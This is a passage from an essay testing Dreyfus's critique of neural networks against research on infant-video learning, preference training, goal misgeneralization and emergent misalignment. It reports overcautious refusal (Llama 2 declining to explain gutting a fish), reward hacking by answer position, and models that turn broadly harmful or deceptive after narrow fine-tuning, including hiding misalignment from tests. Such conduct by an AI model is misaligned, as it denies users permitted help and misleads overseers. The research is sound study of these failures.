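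Across nine tests, the best networks averaged about 70% of the score of a similar network trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network averaged 19%. The network's representations grouped pictures of dogs together, and did the same for birds and for vehicles, although nobody had given it these categories. But the background influenced it more easily than it influenced the ImageNet network. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so the cause may be training on too few different backgrounds rather than lacking an innate idea of an object.

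Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added words to the training data. They took 61 hours of video from the same child, about 1% of its waking life over that period, and paired each thing an adult said with the pictures the camera recorded at that moment. Their model learned to match the two, much as CLIP did with captions. When given a word and four pictures from the child's own life, the model chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When the team shuffled the pairs before training, the score fell to 26.7%. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a white background, the model scored only 34.7%.

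One of the model's mistakes fits Dreyfus's account well. It linked the word "hand" with sand, because adults in the recordings talked about the child's hands mostly when the child was playing in sand. Vong told the journalist Gibney that babies have a lot of experience with their own hands, and that the model lacks this experience. Still, more recordings of people talking about hands in other places might also have corrected the mistake.

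Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, found that models trained separately on three children's recordings could all learn words. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, then used 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children, about seven months of one child's waking life. Their best model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects, but it used a vision network already trained on 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose vision networks were trained only on the children's videos did far worse. Those networks could sort the test photographs almost perfectly, but the models had trouble linking words to things in cluttered homes.

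So a learner needs a good sense of visual similarity before words can teach it much. Frank and colleagues leave open whether infants learn that sense or partly inherit it. They also found that children and the models progress differently. One-year-olds know few of the tested words, although they have had more hours of experience than the models, but children learn very fast in their second year. The models improved more gradually, starting from much smaller amounts of data. The models lack something in children's development, but it could be memory, attention or social understanding as easily as innate knowledge of objects.

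These experiments make it unlikely that a learner needs innate knowledge of objects to form broad categories such as "dog". They don't show that a network could reach a child's level from a child's experience alone.

### The order of experience

Bodies affect what infants see. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) cites a study by Fausey and colleagues, who recorded 143 hours of video from infants' head cameras and found that faces dominate early on and hands later. Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, tested whether this order matters. They had about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, when infants can barely control their posture; 6 to 8 months, when they are learning to sit and crawl; and 10 to 12 months, when they are beginning to walk. They trained networks on the three sets in order of age, in reverse order, or mixed at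 random.

Networks that started with the youngest infants did best, which the team attributed to such infants' view being simple and changing slowly. But the advantage was modest. In one test with 101 kinds of action, the network trained in order of age identified 24.2% correctly, compared with 22.8% for the random mixture and 20.8% for the reverse order. Longer training also narrowed the gap between age order and reverse order.

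Human eyesight also matures. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues worked out from earlier research how sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity develop from birth to age 25. They altered ordinary photographs to match, so that a network's training began with blurred, pale pictures and ended with normal ones. On the texture-or-shape test, the standard network had a shape bias of 34%. One version of the new training raised this to 70% and slightly improved accuracy. Another raised it to 90%, about the same as young children.

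When Lu and colleagues presented the same alterations in a random order, the network relied less on shape, so the order contributed. Most of the effect came from contrast. With only the contrast changes, a network scored 73%, compared with 41% with only the sharpness changes. The texture-or-shape test has known faults, but the new networks were also better at finding abstract shapes hidden in scenes. The strongest version named the hidden shape in 36% of pictures, compared with 9% for the standard network.

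A child's body also affects how often and how well the child sees things. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) compared models that learned the names of objects from an infant's view and from a parent's view. After 200 occasions on which someone named an object, the models scored 16.1% with the infant's view and 8.3% with the parent's. A likely reason, which Sheybani and colleagues describe, is that toddlers bring things that interest them close to their eyes, so these things fill more of the view. But in Orhan and Lake's tests, 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras were nearly as useful as the child's.

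Dreyfus was therefore right that the order and frequency of experience affect how a network generalizes. But he noted that in supervised learning the trainer determines the order. A trainer can copy the order that a body would produce, as Lu and colleagues did by altering photographs on a computer. The network needs the right data in a useful order, but it does not have to collect them by moving around.

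### Satisfaction without needs

Dreyfus contrasted reinforcement learning, where a researcher defines success separately for each task, with human life, where success depends on what satisfies a person. Training on human preferences is a third possibility. People compare two of a system's answers and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

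probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If A scores two points more, the prediction is 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system to produce answers with high scores.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips, and nobody wrote a definition of a good backflip. The method also works for essays, computer programs and advice, so the researcher no longer has to define success for each task.

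This gives a network a human measure of success, but an incomplete one. The reward model is also a network, and it has to generalize from its examples to new answers. If people preferred answers that were both correct and confident, their choices don't determine which of the two qualities it should reward. Raters also judge how an answer looks to them, which can differ from how well it works. For example, they may approve of a recipe after reading it, even though the dish tastes bad.

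It is harder to say whether the system would do better with needs of its own. People can learn standards of success that they do not share. A zookeeper learns which foods suit a snake without wanting to eat mice. Dreyfus could reply that the zookeeper at least knows what hunger is. Results from preference training cannot settle the question, because the systems usually learn first from a great deal of writing by people, who have needs.

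### Collins and Madeleine

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Dreyfus was wrong about the body's role. In *Embedded or Embodied?* (1996), a review of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Collins agreed that human bodies shape human language. If people could not sit, they would hardly have a word for chairs. But he argued that an individual can learn the language, and the common sense that comes with it, by talking to others, even without being able to do most of what those people do.

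Collins's example was Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She was sixty, had been blind from birth, and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, even to read Braille, and had learned about the world from people who talked and read to her. Sacks found her intelligent, eloquent and well informed. Collins concluded that computers need a place in a human community rather than a body.

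Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body. It had a front and a back and an inside and an outside, other people could move it around, and she had physical and emotional feelings. The reply is fair, since she was far from being a disembodied network, but it weakens his position considerably. He had made reaching and gripping his main example of how a body gives people shared similarities, and Madeleine had hardly any experience of either. If she understood the world as other people do, then not everyone needs that experience, and his requirement is reduced to a human brain, a sense of direction and feelings.

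Collins and colleagues later tested the idea in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). Colour-blind people answered written questions while pretending to see colours normally, and judges with normal colour vision generally could not pick them out. People without perfect pitch mostly failed when they pretended to have it. Collins thought the results differed because colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch.

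### Colour without sight

People who were born blind provide a stronger test, because they have never seen any colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Shepard and Cooper (1992) asked people how similar various colours were. Colour-blind people judged reds and greens to be similar when they saw them, but gave much the same answers as other people when they heard only the names. People blind from birth also roughly reproduced the usual order of the colours.

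But people can know about a similarity without using it. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) gave blind and sighted people the names of three fruits or vegetables and asked for the odd one out. Colour influenced the choices of sighted people but did not noticeably influence the choices of people born blind, even those who knew what colour the fruits were. With household objects, where colour matters less, the two groups chose alike.

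The body therefore affects how much weight a person gives to similarity in a given respect, such as colour, even when the person has learned the facts through language. This supports Dreyfus's account of where our sense of similarity comes from. But it counts against his view that a learner must share that sense to cope in our world, because blind people cope very well among sighted people without giving colour the same weight.

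### Sensory knowledge from text

Language models have had even less sensory experience than Madeleine. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes, consonants, loudness levels and timbres. The ratings correlated with human ones in all six. The team's maps of the ratings included the colour wheel, where purple links red and blue, and the spiral of musical pitch, where notes an octave apart lie close together. The team treats the result as a minimum, since better models might extract more from the same text.

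To find what text leaves out, Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four models. Some ratings were about general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, and others were about how much people experience it through each sense or by moving each part of the body. The table gives the number of qualities for which the team found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agree with one another.

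| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for qualities closely related to vision than for others, and Gemini's advantage over PaLM showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Training on pictures probably helped, but the models in each pair may also have differed in other ways.

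The low scores for movement are the best evidence for Dreyfus in this research, because he expected a body to matter most in reaching and gripping. Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people seldom write about how they move. For example, people have little reason to write that they pick up a mug and a jug in much the same way. All four models are also several generations old. Asking a system without a body how much one experiences a flower with one's torso is also odd, and a model could answer badly but still know how to arrange flowers in a vase.

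### What remains untested

A learner needs some initial bias, and it needs some measure of success to learn from its own successes, but neither has to come from its own body. General-purpose networks can form broad categories of objects without innate knowledge of them, and a trainer can choose the order of the learner's experiences. Human preferences can replace a researcher's definition of success, at least where people can judge the results.

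However, all these substitutes came from people with bodies. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited from the child's actions and attention, since the child had decided where to look. The evidence therefore fits Collins's version of the claim, that human similarities depend on human bodies but an individual learner can get them second-hand. It does not show what happens when nobody has passed on the relevant experience.

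Researchers could test this by training two identical networks, one controlling a robot and the other learning only from the robot's recordings. Both would receive the same data in the same order, but only the first could choose what to look at or pick up. Researchers could then ask both networks and people to group objects that none of them had encountered before. If the network controlling the robot agreed with people much more often than the other did, it would have learned something from acting in the world that the other did not learn from the recordings alone.

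## How taught goals and values extend to new situations

Training on human preferences teaches a system a goal through examples, and those examples fit many possible goals, just as examples of a tank fit many possible categories. A mistake about a goal can do more damage than a mistake about a tank. A network that mislabels a photograph gives one wrong answer, which someone may notice and correct, but an agent with the wrong goal plans its actions to achieve that goal, and a more capable agent can get more done before anyone intervenes.

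### Smiles and happiness

Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument in *Magical Categories* against a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine able to do that would recognize human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

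Yudkowsky answered with the tank story and a small example of his own. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, labelled as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled as negative. The rules "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these labels. Even with better vision, whether the machine labels a microscopic smiley face as positive depends on how it learns, while the correct label depends on what its makers want.

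Up to this point, Yudkowsky's argument repeats Dreyfus's second and third premises. He added that the boundaries of some concepts depend on many human values at once, including values that nobody had to consider when labelling the examples. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support. But people who knew all the facts also disagreed about Schiavo, so there was no single human answer for a machine to get wrong. The smiley faces are a better example, because nearly everyone would reject them.

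Yudkowsky also pointed out that a machine could learn perfectly what a smile is and still go wrong, because its makers had taught it the wrong goal. A machine that wanted people to smile would please its makers while it was weak, but might force their faces into permanent smiles once it was strong.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even a correct reward can leave a system with the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system stays competent under new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

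Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The team then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

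The goals "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep going right" all fit the training levels. To test which of the last two the agent had learned, the team let it pass through the end wall. It went through and kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these did not differ significantly when a coin was visible. Two parts of the system had generalized in different ways, neither intended. It is doubtful whether such a system has a single "type" of the kind the Dreyfus brothers described.

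Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In both cases the designers knew which ambiguity to remove. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that relies less on such knowledge. Its agent kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there, and reportedly learned to go for the coin.

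The intended goal is not always obvious. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though a person with the same training might reasonably choose either.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically. They trained 108 agents to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another object. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes that had not appeared in training.

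Training had not rewarded any preference between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the formula from preference training to turn the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores to some of the pairs, and for 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally affected the choices more than colour did, unlike in the earlier maze. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, and when both goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the two rounds could therefore change what an agent pursued.

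The agents' preferences were orderly enough to predict, which counts against Dreyfus's claim that an unrestricted network generalizes arbitrarily. But nobody had decided that a cross should attract an agent more strongly than the colour black does.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to choose answers by their position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment where two goals lead to the same behaviour may produce an agent with the wrong goal, though the proof does not show how often this happens.

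### From insecure code to bad character

The agents in these experiments had simple goals and no earlier training. A language model is first pretrained on human writing, and a surprising experiment showed how much difference that makes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

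The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code to use in teaching.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

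*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the change to erosion of the model's safety training. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

The size of the effect varies enormously from model to model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with publicly available weights on 13 sets of harmful or misleading examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, using only questions outside the subject of the training, and expressed each change as a share of the room there was for things to get worse:

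shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 sets for four of the models.

| | All eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

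The models barely shifted when the team trained them on the same questions with good answers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because it also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8 may have been unaffected only because the fine-tuning adjusted just part of its unusual architecture.

The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers most often use to test for emergent misalignment, although they did become more discriminatory. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. So even when the examples concern good and bad conduct, a network may respond partly to an irrelevant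 property such as the length of an answer.

### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

For a network that has already learned about bad characters from its pretraining, "write insecure code" may not be a simpler lesson than "be a bad character", even though it sounds simpler. Wang and colleagues looked for a representation of such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and, out of 2.1 million components, picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

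Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) traced similar components in four other models to web documents. The documents that matched best were about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

This suggests why a network often learns the broad rule. Strengthening one existing component makes all the bad examples more probable at once, whereas the narrow rule also needs a condition that confines the bad behaviour to code. The broad rule is then more available to the network, in the same sense that a large patch of grass is more available than a small cow.

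Broad misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, only rewarding models for wrong answers. A reward is just a number, so it carries much less information than a written answer about the kind of character who might have written it. They concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing case.

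Other explanations have not been ruled out. Some researchers point to the intentions that the training data imply, and others to the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another.

### Telling the model what the examples are for

Trainers can teach a narrow lesson by changing how they present the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and left the instruction out when they tested the model. It answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead,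 the model stopped using capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

The team's explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Suppose it raises the model's probability of answering in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.99. The error, −log p, then falls from 4.6 to 0.01 before any training, so training has little error left to reduce by changing the model's general habits. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

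The same method worked on insecure code. A model trained with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions when later tested without the instruction. Telling the model during training that the assistant's code often contained subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that did not mention errors failed.

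Every example in the Spanish experiment fits "Spanish", "capitals" and "both", and the team did not add any that would separate these rules. A single sentence changed which rule the model learned. Under Dreyfus's dilemma, designers must either restrict a network in advance or accept arbitrary generalization. Telling the network what the examples are for is a third option, but it has limits. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts could still bring out the broad misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that a model passed the standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

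### Whether people would draw the same line

Emergent misalignment fits Dreyfus's account of how networks go wrong. The training examples fit more than one type of behavior, and something other than the examples determined which type the model learned. The model then went far beyond anything in the training data. After training on bad code, it called for the end of humanity, which few people would have predicted.

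But people would recognize this type of person. Someone who learns that a builder secretly leaves out the fireproofing will not trust him with their savings either, because we expect people who are dishonest in one matter to be dishonest in others. The control experiment with code for teaching supports this reading. Insecure code written for a class may be identical, line by line, to insecure code passed off as safe, and differ only in whether the programmer is deceiving the user. Dreyfus thought a network would miss this kind of difference, which depends on human purposes. A model that groups bad car advice with bank robbery has learned a kind of similarity that matters a great deal to people.

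The way models generalize matches the way people do only imperfectly. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became broadly misaligned too. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model treats odd tastes as a sign of bad intent, an inference that some people also make but hardly anyone would call a good one.

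Models that are equally misaligned can misbehave in different ways, which suggests that good and bad character are not a single scale. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. The standard score accounted for about 60% of the variation in behaviour, so something like general badness explains much, but not all, of what these models learned.

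Some similarities between training examples are invisible to people. Qureshi describes an experiment in which a model trained to prefer owls generated lists of seemingly meaningless numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had filtered out numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models had developed from the same base model, so the numbers probably carried traces of that model's weights. This fits the Dreyfus brothers' claim that a network's starting weights help determine how it generalizes.

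### Natural abstractions

A general theory of which concepts different learners share would help predict when their generalizations will match. The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks many human concepts are *natural abstractions*, summaries that almost any capable learner would find useful. This resembles the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but Wentworth starts from how information spreads through the world. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a tree, where the exact position of each molecule makes no noticeable difference to anything far away. Other facts about the tree do make a difference, and a learner with limited memory benefits from keeping only those.

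Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later said he had meant the things people care about, and that he was unsure whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the idea into a theorem. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the gas in opposite corners of a sealed room. A concept Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

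1. P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
2. Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either part alone.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either corner, and once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything more about the motions of the molecules in one corner from those in the other.

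Suppose a second learner makes the same predictions about the gas but uses different concepts, which also account for everything the two corners have in common. The theorem guarantees that the temperature can be calculated from those concepts. Since the temperature can be determined from either corner, it is part of what the corners have in common, all of which the second learner's concepts must already contain. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, this guarantee holds only for natural latents.

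The theorem is less reassuring in the tank case. In the original photographs, sunshine meets the conditions better than a tank does, because nearly every patch shows the weather and only one or two show the tank. A learner with wider experience would have more ways to detect a tank, such as its noise and its tracks, so "tank" might become a natural latent too. The learner would then share both concepts with us, but the theorem does not determine which one it would take the labels to mean.

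In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggested that his main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether human concepts would translate into those of a powerful AI. Yudkowsky had written that such a system would not think with the same concepts as humans. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky allowed that it might well share a concept such as "electron". He expected larger differences in concepts that depend on what goes on inside the thinker, and he included human values among these. For example, a machine that never experiences effort might have no concept corresponding to "easy to understand".

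Another commenter replied that a system that predicts human behaviour has to model what goes on inside people. The evidence so far favours this reply. Language models learned from text which colours, tastes and musical notes people find alike, and these similarities depend on human senses that the models lack. Wang and colleagues also understood the components they found in GPT-4o well enough to name them. But this evidence is about today's systems, and Yudkowsky is concerned about much more powerful ones.

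### Small differences under strong optimization

A concept that nearly matches ours may be good enough for sorting examples but dangerous as a target. Suppose a system rates plans by how good they are for people, and its ratings match ours except for one plan in a million, which it rates far too highly. If it picks a plan at random, the risk of getting one of these is one in a million. If it generates ten million plans and carries out the one with the highest rating, the probability that at least one of them is badly overrated is

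1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

and the overrated plan is the one it will choose. Adversarial examples arise in much the same way, since an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which a good classifier fails.

The danger therefore depends on how the system uses the concept as well as on how accurate the concept is. Image generators now produce realistic faces, although they learned what a face is only from examples. They aim for pictures like the ones in their training data. But a search for the picture that a classifier rates as most like a face can end in a meaningless pattern. In the same way, a system that imitates decent people depends less on having an accurate concept of decency than one that searches for whatever action scores highest. Reinforcement learning pushes systems towards this kind of search.

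Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this argument to emergent misalignment in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the finding slightly good news, since training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in others. But they doubt that what the model has learned to treat as "good" would still be good if a far more intelligent system pursued it with all its power. The learned concept might, for instance, give too much weight to social approval. They mention Llama 2, an older model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. That mistake is harmless, and newer models may not make it, but it shows how a concept can be right about most cases and still misclassify others.

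### Having a concept and acting on it

Dreyfus's objection is about whether a network can tell which actions people would call honest, not whether that knowledge guides what it does. The two can be separate, since a successful con artist understands honesty very well. If a network does not recognize the similarities that we do, it cannot reliably do what we want, even when its training aimed at the right goals. A network that does recognize them can use them for any purpose, including a bad one.

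On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of ChatGPT, which says when asked that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but has encouraged such delusions in conversation. More examples of what counts as a delusion would not have fixed this, because the model could already describe the right behaviour.

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a model can represent the difference between good and bad conduct and still behave badly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and completely removed the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model the difference from scratch. It more probably represented the difference throughout, and the new training changed which side guided its answers. Good behaviour was encouragingly easy to restore,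 but a few thousand examples of insecure code had been enough to remove it.

In a 2020 essay, Wentworth also treated pointing a system at human values as harder than getting it to learn them. He hoped that a network with a good representation of human values would use it to interpret rough data about what people want. The data must be good enough to make human values a better guess than other goals. But if they are too good, the system can do better by predicting the people who supply the data, including their mistakes. A system trained on human ratings would then learn to produce answers that raters approve of, even where the raters are wrong. Wentworth acknowledged that there might be no level of quality between too poor and too good, and gave the plan about a 10% chance of working.
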